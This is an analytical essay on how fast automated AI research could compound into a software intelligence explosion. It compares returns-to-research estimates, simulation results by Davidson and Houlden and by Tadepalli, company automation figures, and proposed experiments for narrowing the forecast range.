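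I think 37% is too harsh. Researchers who had only small computers would have looked for methods that work on them, and would probably have found some that researchers with growing computers never needed. Hardware during an explosion, even if fixed, would also be enormous by past standards, so a new design that helps only at large scale would help immediately. For example, replacing an LSTM with a transformer in a typical notable training run of 2023 would have brought the whole 352-fold gain without extra chips.

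Somebody still has to discover the new design, which might look unimpressive in a small experiment. Davidson responds in the Forethought essay that abundant AI researchers could run smaller experiments and choose them better. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems might find advances that need no experiments, or turn to approaches that rely less on compute. They also note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to much larger ones.

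Gundlach and colleagues' work partly supports this reply. They saw the transformer's advantage growing within a set of tiny models, so a researcher with a small budget could have noticed the trend. But they already knew which design had won. Identifying it among hundreds of candidates would have been harder, and small differences in how carefully someone tunes each one can hide or mimic a trend.

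The change worth 3.7-fold shows that extrapolating from small training runs can mislead. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI used such runs to work out how developers should divide a growing compute budget. They recommended putting too much of it into bigger models and too little into data. A team at DeepMind corrected the advice in 2022, and later researchers traced part of the error to the small size of the original models. Chan and colleagues cite both papers as examples of successful extrapolation, but only the DeepMind paper is one.

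Whitfill and Wu's second version includes a term for this skill. If a company can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of its frontier run, it can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. To affect that, experiments have to keep shrinking relative to the frontier run as the number of AI researchers grows. If nothing else could replace experiments, making full use of a million times as much labour would require them to be a million times smaller still.

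### The window under each answer

Suppose the historical r, with staff and compute growing together, is 1.6 and λ is 0.6, so β is 0.375. Suppose also that labour's share starts at a half, automation multiplies labour by 900, software had been doubling every three months, and better software adds AI researchers but no useful experiments. The elasticity then determines both the initial speed-up and how the pace of progress changes afterwards.

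| Elasticity of substitution | Initial speed-up | Time for a 32-fold gain | Time for a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 27 months | 150 years |
| 0.7 | 2.5 times | 11 months | 58 years |
| 0.89 | 5 times | 4 months | 9 years |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.2 months | 13 months |
| 2.58 | 30 times | 11 days | 20 days |

With strong complementarity, a high historical r makes little difference, because the extra labour soon runs short of compute for experiments. At 0.7, the fastest possible pace is 2.6 times the old one, and it would last only if β were close to zero. Even then, 20 doublings would take almost two years. In practice, progress would depend mainly on how fast companies could buy more chips.

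With an elasticity of 2.58, the historical estimate of 1.6 barely changes and the window shrinks to under three weeks. The three-week figure shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it leaves out training times and depends on a relationship fitted to 27 observations still holding after a 900-fold increase in labour.

If better software reduces the compute needed for useful experiments as fast as it adds researchers, a low elasticity slows progress much less. The million-fold gain then takes about four months at 0.89, instead of the nine years in the table, and about eight months at 0.7, instead of 58 years. Whether experiments must grow with the frontier can therefore matter more than the elasticity.

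Unlike r, the elasticity also strongly affects how long a 32-fold gain takes, because it changes the initial speed-up. That gain takes 11 months at an elasticity of 0.7 and 11 days at 2.58. A company that fully automated its research on fixed hardware could use its first few doublings to begin telling these cases apart, but at 2.58 it would have less than two weeks to do so.

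## Simulations: how uncertain returns become a range of durations

The historical record is consistent with values of r well below and well above one, and the evidence on experimental compute widens that range. Forecasters usually handle this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many thousands of times, each time with a random value for each uncertain input. The share of runs with a given outcome serves as a rough probability of that outcome. This probability depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

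### Four inputs

Davidson and Houlden, whose simulation dates from August 2025, draw four numbers for each run.

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the effective limit, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Parallel-research exponent, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

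Every distance to the limit within the range is equally likely. The other three inputs are spread evenly on a log scale, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. No run uses a value outside the ranges, such as an r of 0.3 or a speed-up of 40.

The simulation also draws each number independently, which is questionable for the speed-up and p because both describe how much extra research labour helps. If automation multiplies labour by 900 and all the increase comes from extra copies, the speed-up should be 900^p. That is about 3 when p is 0.15, 8 when p is 0.3 and 59 when p is 0.6.

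When the two inputs are linked in this way and r is 2.0, raising p from its lowest value to its highest shortens the window from 14 months to eight days. With the speed-up fixed at 8, the same increase in p shortens it only from 4.8 months to 2.0 months. Independent draws rarely pair a high p with a very high speed-up, so the simulation probably produces too few extremely short windows, and too few long ones among the runs with high r.

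### How much faster research becomes on the first day

The speed-up is the ratio of the pace of software progress just after full automation to the pace from 2020 to 2024. Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of this ratio for an AI workforce of the size they assume.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers estimate the total gain directly | 10 |
| The same researchers estimate each source of gain separately | 28 |
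| Researchers estimate how much less compute would slow them down | 21 |
| *AI 2027* adds up specific gains from AI that matches top human coders | 5 |
| *AI 2027* does the same for AI that matches the best human researchers | 417 |
| The equation for research input, with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 | 15 |

The five researchers' direct estimates of the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this for software because they attribute half of recent progress to it, so software must improve ten times as fast as before to produce a fivefold speed-up by itself. When the same researchers considered fewer bugs, smaller experiments and other gains one at a time, their answers implied a speed-up almost three times as large. The difference may arise because some of the gains overlap or because people find it hard to imagine the total,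 but five respondents are too few to tell.

The third estimate comes from interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in 2025. Researchers thought a tenfold cut in their compute would slow them by only 40%. A much larger workforce has to share the same chips, but the extra researchers can still get a lot done if each one needs little compute.

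The equation gives 15 because it treats thinking speed and the number of researchers differently. Thirty times as many researchers raise the pace 2.8-fold, after the loss from working in parallel. Making them think 30 times as fast raises it a further 5.5-fold, since a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anybody's work. If the entire 900-fold increase came from extra copies, the speed-up would be only 7.7. After the first day, though, the model counts every software improvement as extra copies, even one that makes each AI system think faster. Faster thinking therefore adds less to the modelled pace during the explosion than it does in the starting estimate of 15.

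Chan and colleagues offer a way to check the size of the workforce. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens used per run gives 20 million AI researchers, and they allow for an error of a factor of ten either way.

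For a company with, say, 3,000 human researchers, that would be about 700 to 70,000 times the labour. With p at 0.3, the speed-up would be between 7 and 28, mostly in the upper half of Davidson and Houlden's range. This assumes that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems, and that the company diverts all its computing power for running models from customers to research.

Davidson and Houlden nevertheless choose a median speed-up of 8, lower than all but one of the figures in the table. They expect weaker AI systems to speed up research before full automation and use up some of the easy improvements, leaving less for the fully automated workforce to gain. They present the choice as deliberately conservative. Half of their runs therefore have a speed-up below 8, although only the estimate for top human coders is that low.

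### What "years of progress in one year" measures

Davidson and Houlden report how many years of AI progress, at the recent pace, fit into a shorter period.

| Amount of progress | Share of runs that fit it into 12 months | Share of runs that fit it into 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress here includes gains from both software and hardware. Half of the recent pace is attributed to software, so one year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings of S at one every three months. Three years of overall progress is 24 doublings, and ten years is 80. A million-fold gain in S is about 20 doublings, or two and a half years of overall progress.

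The table reports how much progress happens in a fixed time, unlike a window, which is the time needed for a fixed amount of progress. The 57% is therefore close to the chance that a 17-million-fold gain (24 doublings) takes a year or less. The two measures can differ because the simulation counts any 12-month stretch of a run, including one that starts late.

Suppose the initial speed-up is 2, r starts at 2.0, p is 0.3 and the effective limit is at the central estimate. The first 12 months then contain less than two years of progress, while the 12 months starting in about month ten contain more than five. This run counts towards the 57% because that statistic covers only the fastest year. The statistic therefore leaves out the ten months of much slower progress that people would have had first, which could be the most useful time.

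Many of the runs counted in the 57% have r below one, so their progress slows from the first day. The 57% is therefore not the chance that r exceeds one either, because the outcome also depends on the initial speed-up. If r is exactly one, three years of progress fit into one year whenever the initial speed-up is at least 6. With p at 0.3 and no effective limit, a speed-up of 8 is enough if r is at least 0.9, and a speed-up of 32 is enough even if r is only 0.64. With a speed-up of 2, r would have to be about 2.6.

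Fitting ten years of progress into one is harder. At a constant pace, it would take a 20-fold speed-up, and in 40% of runs the effective limit is less than ten years of progress away, so no speed would be enough. One reader reran the model without a limit and found that about 60% of runs fitted ten years into one, compared with 18% in the original model. With the limit in place but r held constant until software reached it, 33% did. Most of the gap between the 57% and the 18% comes from the assumed limit, which is the input with the weakest evidence.

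Simulation runs that compress several years of progress into one year usually do so in a few months. Among those that fit three years of progress into 12 months, about seven in ten also fit it into four, which requires software to double every five days on average. Among those that fit ten years of progress into 12 months, two-thirds do so within four. Readers who see a probability for "within a year" may therefore wrongly assume that people would have most of a year.

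A variant of the simulation lets AI's contribution build up over five years before full automation. The share of runs that fit three years of progress into one year hardly changes, at 59%, but the share that fit in ten years of progress almost doubles, to 32%. Because this variant starts from today's less developed software, Davidson and Houlden raise the median r to 1.7 and move the limit three years of progress further away. They think these changes explain the difference more than the gradual start does.

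### The windows those inputs imply

Davidson and Houlden don't report how long a million-fold gain takes across their runs, but we can calculate it from the time formula, using their ranges for r and the initial speed-up. The values in the table assume that p is fixed at 0.3 and that there is no effective limit.

| Length of the window | Share of cases with a shorter window |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% |
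| 3 months | 25% |
| 6 months | 44% |
| 1 year | 63% |
| 3 years | 80% |
| 10 years | 90% |

The median window is about seven and a half months, and the middle 80% of cases run from about six weeks to about ten years. A few cases with very low r take more than a century, which raises the average to about four years. Those cases assume that nobody buys more chips, so the average has little practical meaning. Adding the central estimate of the effective limit would lower the 63% by roughly four percentage points.

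Each input affects a different end of this distribution. If we knew the speed-up was 8 but didn't know r, the middle 80% of windows would still run from 2.8 months to almost nine years. If we knew r was 1.2 but didn't know the speed-up, they would run from 1.8 to 17 months. Learning r would therefore rule out the very long windows but few of the short ones.

With p at 0.3, any window under six weeks requires a speed-up of about 14 or more, because even the highest r in the range can't offset a smaller one. Any window over ten years requires an r below about 0.63, because at a higher r even the smallest speed-up would bring the million-fold gain sooner.

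### The argument over false precision

When Davidson posted the paper online, a critic objected that the model was far more detailed than anybody's knowledge of its inputs. Half of the evidence on the initial speed-up, for example, came from guesses by a few employees at AI companies. The critic worried that a 40-page paper with equations and a simulation would lead busy readers to overestimate the evidence behind its headline. The announcement had also said the paper forecast "exactly" how big an explosion would be.

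Davidson agreed that the word was a mistake and removed it, but he defended the rest. He replied that the model itself is four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several directions. He said that dropping the simulation would not have improved his guesses about the inputs and would have left him less sure what they implied together. He added that publishing it let other people change the numbers. He conceded that the uncertainty about the effective limit was much wider than the range he had used, and said that he had cut some caveats from an earlier draft after reviewers found them excessive.

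An informal guess about the window also relies on guesses about r and the speed-up, but a model makes them explicit, so readers can check whether they fit together. This makes the calculation worth doing even when its inputs are uncertain. Another reader argued that an informal guess might be better than a model, because a calculation is only as accurate as its worst input. That would be a good reason to ignore the second digit of 57%, which Davidson and Houlden themselves round to 60%.

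Davidson reran the model with a much more distant limit, allowing up to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement beyond human learning instead of ten. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of 15 years of progress within four months rose from almost nothing to about 10%. The critic was right that a poorly known limit makes the most dramatic forecasts unreliable, but the limit matters much less for a million-fold gain.

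A less noticed exchange affects the window more. Davidson's median inputs imply that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes AI systems good enough to do research four times as fast. In the discussion, he estimated the same quantity from the *AI 2027* survey and another author's figures, and got a factor of 2.2. He called the discrepancy fairly big, but thought it arose partly because the figures measured different things.

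If 2.2 is right, each doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.1 doublings of S, not the two he used to estimate r. The median r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.7, and the chance that r exceeds one from 58% to about a third. With p and the first doubling unchanged, the window at the median r would grow from 5.5 months to 22. The figure of two comes from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, while the figure of 1.1 rests partly on a survey of AI researchers.

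### Two conditions and a yes-or-no answer

Tadepalli objects to combining skill and efficiency in one number. In the standard equation, enough first-year computer science students could replace any brilliant researcher, which he finds implausible. He therefore tracks two quantities. Efficiency is how much research work a chip does on the tasks that AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform.

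A software intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems race through their own tasks and then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same fixed amount of AI labour spreads over more tasks, and no additional AI researchers appear. Tadepalli measures each condition as a ratio that must exceed one:

efficiency returns = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research labour)

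capability returns = (rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research labour)

Here σ measures how easily progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another. A higher σ makes the remaining human tasks less of an obstacle, so the capability condition is easier to meet.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates indirectly what share of the research only humans can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software and estimates how research work is spread over short and long tasks. With his baseline numbers, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the task length doubles.

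| Quantity | Baseline | Median of the simulation | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The baseline capability returns are well above the simulation's median because Tadepalli's preferred values for σ and for the spread of task lengths are in the upper parts of their ranges. The estimate of that spread also relies on only 15 tasks, those in METR's collection that took skilled people more than four hours. Including all 27 tasks that took more than one hour would lower the baseline capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4, which is still above one.

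Both conditions hold in 49% of the 200,000 draws. In another 37%, only the capability condition holds, and efficiency improves too slowly for an explosion. Only the efficiency condition holds in 7%, and neither holds in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because his ranges merely cover the published evidence and most of the data describe the past.

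He also calculates which measurement would reduce the uncertainty most. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. An explosion occurs in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The growth of METR's task length accounts for almost none of the uncertainty. Chan and colleagues report that this length has doubled about every three months since 2024, but using this faster rate in the simulation would hardly change the 49%.

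Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency progress, and the answer depends heavily on how he weights them.

| Source of the estimate | Growth per year | Weight | Efficiency returns from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to run open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 2.7 times | 1/6 | 1.15 |
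| Compute needed to train image-recognition models | 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in training efficiency that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Without the last source, the baseline would be 1.26 instead of 1.07. There is a strong case for including that source, because a loop on fixed hardware couldn't rely on gains that come from growing scale. But Tadepalli averages the four rates and then sets the width of his distribution from the average uncertainty within each source, leaving out the disagreement between them. His 95% range for efficiency growth runs from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, so the simulation almost never draws a rate near 1.1-fold, even though one of his four sources gives that rate. The true uncertainty is wider than his intervals, especially on the low side.

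Tadepalli's simulation tests whether an explosion occurs but doesn't estimate the time available. He counts a run as an explosion if progress keeps accelerating as technology improves without limit, however slowly the acceleration builds. His data determine the ratios between the exponents but not their sizes, which set the pace. People also keep a small share of the research tasks throughout his model, so full automation, which would mark the start of the window, never happens.

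He suggests a policy cap and calculates that, at his baseline, lowering efficiency returns by about 6%, to one, would rule out an explosion in the model. If we put the same change into the time formula, with p at 0.3 and a first doubling of 0.375 months, the million-fold gain takes 7.5 months instead of 6.6. The cap would prevent the explosion by definition but delay the million-fold gain by less than four weeks. Lowering r to 0.6 instead would delay it by more than two and a half years.

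### From published intervals to windows

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, gives 90% intervals for r. These convert directly into 90% intervals for the window, because a higher r always means a shorter window. If r has a 5% chance of being below some value, the window has a 5% chance of being longer than the one that value gives.

The conversion assumes that the r of human research carries over to automated research on fixed hardware and stays constant for 20 doublings. As before, p is 0.3 and software was doubling every three months before automation. The first doubling then takes 0.375 months with an initial speed-up of 8, 1.5 months with a speed-up of 2, and just under three days with a speed-up of 32.

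| Field | 90% interval for r | Window with a speed-up of 2 | Window with a speed-up of 8 | Window with a speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727 to 2.094 | 13 months to 5.8 years | 3.2 to 17 months | 25 days to 4.3 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.380 to 2.708 | 11 months to 270 years | 2.8 months to 68 years | 22 days to 17 years |
| Language models | 1.069 to 3.212 | 11 to 26 months | 2.7 to 6.6 months | 20 to 50 days |

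The shortest plausible window ranges from three weeks to most of a year depending on the speed-up, and better estimates of r would hardly change that range. The longest window depends far more on r. With a speed-up of 8, the longest window for reinforcement learning is more than 120 times the longest for language models, whereas varying the speed-up across its whole range changes any window by a factor of only 16.

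The central estimates are much closer together. With a speed-up of 8, an r of 1.26 for computer vision gives a window of 5.1 months, and an r of 1.89 for language models gives 3.5 months. The choice of field therefore seems to matter little if you look only at the central estimates.

The narrow range in the language-model row depends on attributing all of the historical progress to researchers. If growth in experimental compute produced half of it, the interval for r on fixed hardware would be 0.53 to 1.6 instead of 1.07 to 3.2. With a speed-up of 8, the window would then run from 3.9 months to 5.7 years, which is about six weeks longer at the short end and ten times as long at the long end. An even split seems to me at least as likely as the original assumption, so I would not treat 6.6 months as a safe upper limit.

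The starting pace can matter just as much as r, so two groups could agree about r and still disagree about whether people would have months or years. Chan and colleagues use the same three fields for their 17-month estimate, but they start from a doubling time of 4.5 months with no initial speed-up, which is 12 times the 0.375 months in the middle column. If p is still 0.3, every month in that column becomes a year, and the window for language models runs from 2.7 to 6.6 years.

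### Forecasts built from milestones

Some forecasters avoid estimating r directly. The takeoff supplement to *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland (2025), divides the path to superintelligence into milestones. For each step between milestones, it estimates how long human researchers would take without AI and how much faster AI makes the work. If a step would take people five years and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes one year, or less if the speed-up grows during the step.

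This method can use judgements about particular skills, which the equation for r leaves out. One important skill is research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. The supplement's superhuman coder matches the best people at writing code but lags behind them in research taste, while its superhuman AI researcher matches the best people at everything in AI research. Davidson and Houlden think their starting point is probably closer to the coder.

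The choice of starting point explains much of the apparent disagreement about speed. The supplement's analysis gives a speed-up of 5 for the coder and 417 for the researcher. With a speed-up of 417, the time formula would put the million-fold gain at about three days if r is 1.2, and at about three weeks even if r is 0.6. Nobody could train a new system from scratch in three days, so the formula is unrealistic at that speed. Much of the time people would have to respond may come between the two milestones, and a window that starts with the superhuman researcher excludes it.

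The milestone method also depends on the returns to research. If research has become 50 times as fast, a step that would have taken people 20 years takes about five months, and one that would have taken them 200 years takes four years. Progress accelerates only if the speed-up grows faster than the human working time each step requires, and r describes this same relationship between research labour and difficulty. Estimating how long people would need to build something far more intelligent than themselves is at least as speculative as extrapolating r.

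Davidson and Houlden describe the supplement's forecast as near the aggressive end of their range. By their rough calculation, their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the supplement's median scenario. Someone who accepts their ranges therefore cannot dismiss the supplement's faster forecast.

The AI Futures Project has since built a model that simulates the feedback loop instead of adding up separate steps. Research taste is central to it, and the late stage of takeoff depends on whether taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. This is also a condition on returns, but it concerns the quality of research decisions instead of the number of researchers. Historical counts of authors and employees provide little evidence about it, because human researchers' taste has not doubled every few months. Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out this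 route to an explosion, since it counts better-than-human taste only as a gain in efficiency.

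## Company measurements and the experiments that could narrow the range

The simulations use wide ranges for r and the initial speed-up partly because AI companies publish little of the data that would narrow them. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released figures on how much of their research AI systems do. Those figures are more useful for estimating the speed-up than for estimating r. Experiments would be more informative about r.

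### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop could already keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in staff or chips, even though people still do much of the research. Their test multiplies three quantities:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above one.

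The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Effort combines human labour, experimental compute and inference compute (the computing power that runs AI systems as researchers). Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending, which they use to measure its contribution. If salaries take 40% of the budget and compute takes 60%, and in one year staff double and compute triples, research effort grows by a factor of 2^0.4 × 3^0.6, or about 2.6.

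They use estimates in which algorithmic efficiency, staff and experimental compute all roughly triple each year, which gives a return to research of one. They ignore growth in inference compute at this step because they think its share of spending is still low, though no company publishes that share.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures capability by combining many benchmarks into one score. Doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. For the feedback loop to sustain itself, that gain has to double research effort, so each point has to raise effort by roughly 15%.

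They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point, which compounds to a fourfold rise over 16 points. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. With a gain of 9% per point, the product of the three quantities is about 0.6.

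That 0.6 isn't an estimate of r, which describes research after full automation. Better AI adds less to research effort while people do much of the work, so the product should rise as AI takes over more tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think it is already rising. They argue that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

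Better data could change the verdict. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho now guesses, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only the work that people do. If that work makes up half of research effort, total effort has only doubled. That is a gain of about 4% per point, which is too low on either assumption.

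Spending data would provide a check that doesn't depend on surveys. Older estimates suggest that one more point on the index is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. At those rates, the loop would reach the 15% threshold only if inference compute made up at least half of all research spending.

An experiment by METR suggests that extra AI labour may also lose its value quickly. METR compared how much people and AI agents could speed up the training of a small language model for a given amount of money. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars. If all AI research worked like this, p and r would both be low. The agents' results come from a single run, though, and later agents may not stall so soon.

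### What the company figures measure

Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did at least large parts of the task in more than 90% of the work, and people had some involvement in all of it.

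The figure is one of a set of measures that Anthropic introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models rated the level of automation. Business Today noted in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's own work and the lack of a standard method.

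Even a perfect version of this index would not measure r, which depends on how the pace of research responds as software improves. The index only shows how much of the work AI does at a given time. Two companies could both reach 100%, after which software progress would speed up at the one with an r of 2 and slow down at the one with an r of 0.5.

The share of work automated doesn't measure the speed-up either. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster. Claude also speeds up work that it doesn't lead, so the gain could be larger, but the steps that people do can slow the whole process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it. The 26% is more useful for judging when full automation, and therefore the window,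 might begin.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures work in hours and reports that in mid-August, the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. Each researcher who ran experiments also ran more of them than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had grown significantly too. People had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

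If each agent-workday were worth a full human workday, OpenAI's research labour would have grown about fourfold. With p at 0.3, that would make software progress 53% faster. If an agent-workday were worth a tenth as much, progress would be only 8% faster. OpenAI doesn't report which assumption is closer to the truth, and it expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

Agents also create a new problem for estimates of r that count only staff. If agents speed up software progress while headcount grows at its usual rate, dividing the growth rate of software by that of headcount gives a higher r even if the true value hasn't changed. Analysts could then mistake the first effects of automation for a rise in the returns to research. To avoid this, they need to know how much inference compute companies use for research and how much it contributes to software progress.

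### Disagreement about the pace

Anthropic has estimated that to double the overall pace of progress, AI would have to raise the productivity of the company's researchers about ten times as much as it does now, or about 40-fold if the current gain is fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and puts the requirement at about fivefold, if productivity means how fast each person's work gets done.

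This is mostly a disagreement about p. If the pace rises as a power of labour, the exponent is 2.3 times as large when doubling the pace takes five times the labour as when it takes 40 times. With the difficulty exponent β unchanged, r would differ by the same factor, enough to move it from 0.7 to 1.6. The surveys can't settle this because staff find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

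Benchmarks provide a separate check. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest signal of acceleration, but warns that one striking result could come from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. He concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not by enough to speed up progress much. Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies.

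Some company leaders expect much faster change. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

Both men also contributed to the paper by Chan and colleagues, which says that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Their view of the present is therefore close to that of Cunningham and colleagues. The larger disagreement is about how the loop will behave once AI does nearly all the research, which current productivity figures don't measure.

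### Three experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now add more than further statistical work on the historical record. Their own estimates of r from that record range from below one to well above it. They suggest three subjects for experiments but leave the designs open.

To measure how much progress comes from better data, researchers could train small models with every combination of old and new algorithms and old and new data, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. If new data accounted for most of the improvement, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely. Suppose the historical r is 1.6 and half of the doublings came from data that people produced. If AI systems couldn't make equally useful data, r would fall to 0.8. If algorithms accounted for nearly all the improvement, this reason for lowering r wouldn't apply.

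To measure how much progress depends on experimental compute, a company could randomly give research teams of equal size different amounts of compute, then compare how much each team improved the software. Suppose λ/β is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, and λ is 0.6. On fixed hardware, r is above one only if labour accounts for more than about 53% of research input. If it does, teams with twice the compute would make less than 22% more progress than the others. A larger gain would suggest that r is below one.

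Research output varies widely, so this experiment would have to be large. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research input, which implies that doubling it would raise output by 32%. If the true share were one-third, the gain would be 15%. If the output of equally equipped teams typically differs by a factor of two, a reliable test would need almost 400 teams in each group to tell these gains apart. Giving one group ten times the compute would reduce that to about 36. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of people, which would make even the larger number practical, although agents may depend on compute differently from human researchers.

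Researchers could test whether small experiments predict large ones by ranking many proposed improvements in small training runs, then repeating the test in runs ten, a hundred and a thousand times as large. If the ranking held, AI researchers could learn most of what they need from small runs, and r on fixed hardware would be closer to the historical λ/β. If the ranking changed as the runs grew, extra researchers would soon run out of useful experiments, and r would probably be below one. Only a company with enough compute for a frontier training run could do the largest runs.

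One reader replied that it would be better to study the obstacles to automating real research, such as how much data AI systems need to learn a new task. That would help predict when the window starts but reveal less about how long it lasts. Ho and Whitfill warn that the results of good experiments could still be used in a bad model. For example, none of the three experiments would show whether p stays the same after a 900-fold increase in labour.

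### Data that companies could report

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The table combines their list with a few requests from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Data | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, and the compute used to train recent models | r and the length of the first doubling |
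| Research spending on staff, experimental compute and inference compute | Labour's share of research input, and so r on fixed hardware |
| Share of research contributions that AI systems produce | How close a company is to full automation |
| Length of training runs and experiments | The minimum generation time |
| How far data and hard-to-automate tasks limit progress | Whether the loop would slow after a fast start |
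| How companies decide to widen internal use of AI, supervise it and handle incidents | Whether people could respond within the window |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also proposes tracking how researchers divide their time. This would help show which tasks AI has not taken over, and therefore where the next delays are likely.

As a cheaper substitute for randomised experiments, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Answers of 23%, 23% and 52% would imply that p is 0.3, λ is 0.6 and labour's share is a half.

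Survey questions about doubling the number of researchers would reveal little about how easily labour can replace compute. With an elasticity of 0.7, doubling would bring a 21% gain instead of 23%, a difference too small for managers to judge. Ten times the researchers would bring a 69% gain instead of 100%, so the survey should also ask about large changes.

### What a narrower range of r would be worth

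Suppose we know only that r is between 0.7 and 2.1, roughly the interval for computer vision. Good experiments might narrow the range to between 0.7 and 0.9, or between 1.5 and 2.1. The table shows the window for each range, with p at 0.3 and no effective limit.

| Range of r | Window with a speed-up of 8 | Window with a speed-up anywhere from 2 to 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 2.1 | 3.2 to 20 months | 25 days to 6.6 years |
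| 0.7 to 0.9 | 9.4 to 20 months | 2.4 months to 6.6 years |
| 1.5 to 2.1 | 3.2 to 4.2 months | 25 days to 17 months |

With a speed-up of 8, the original range of windows is about 17 months wide. Learning that r is between 0.7 and 0.9 removes six-sevenths of the uncertainty about r, but the possible windows still differ by more than ten months. They differ by only a month if r is known to be between 1.5 and 2.1, even though that range for r is three times as wide.

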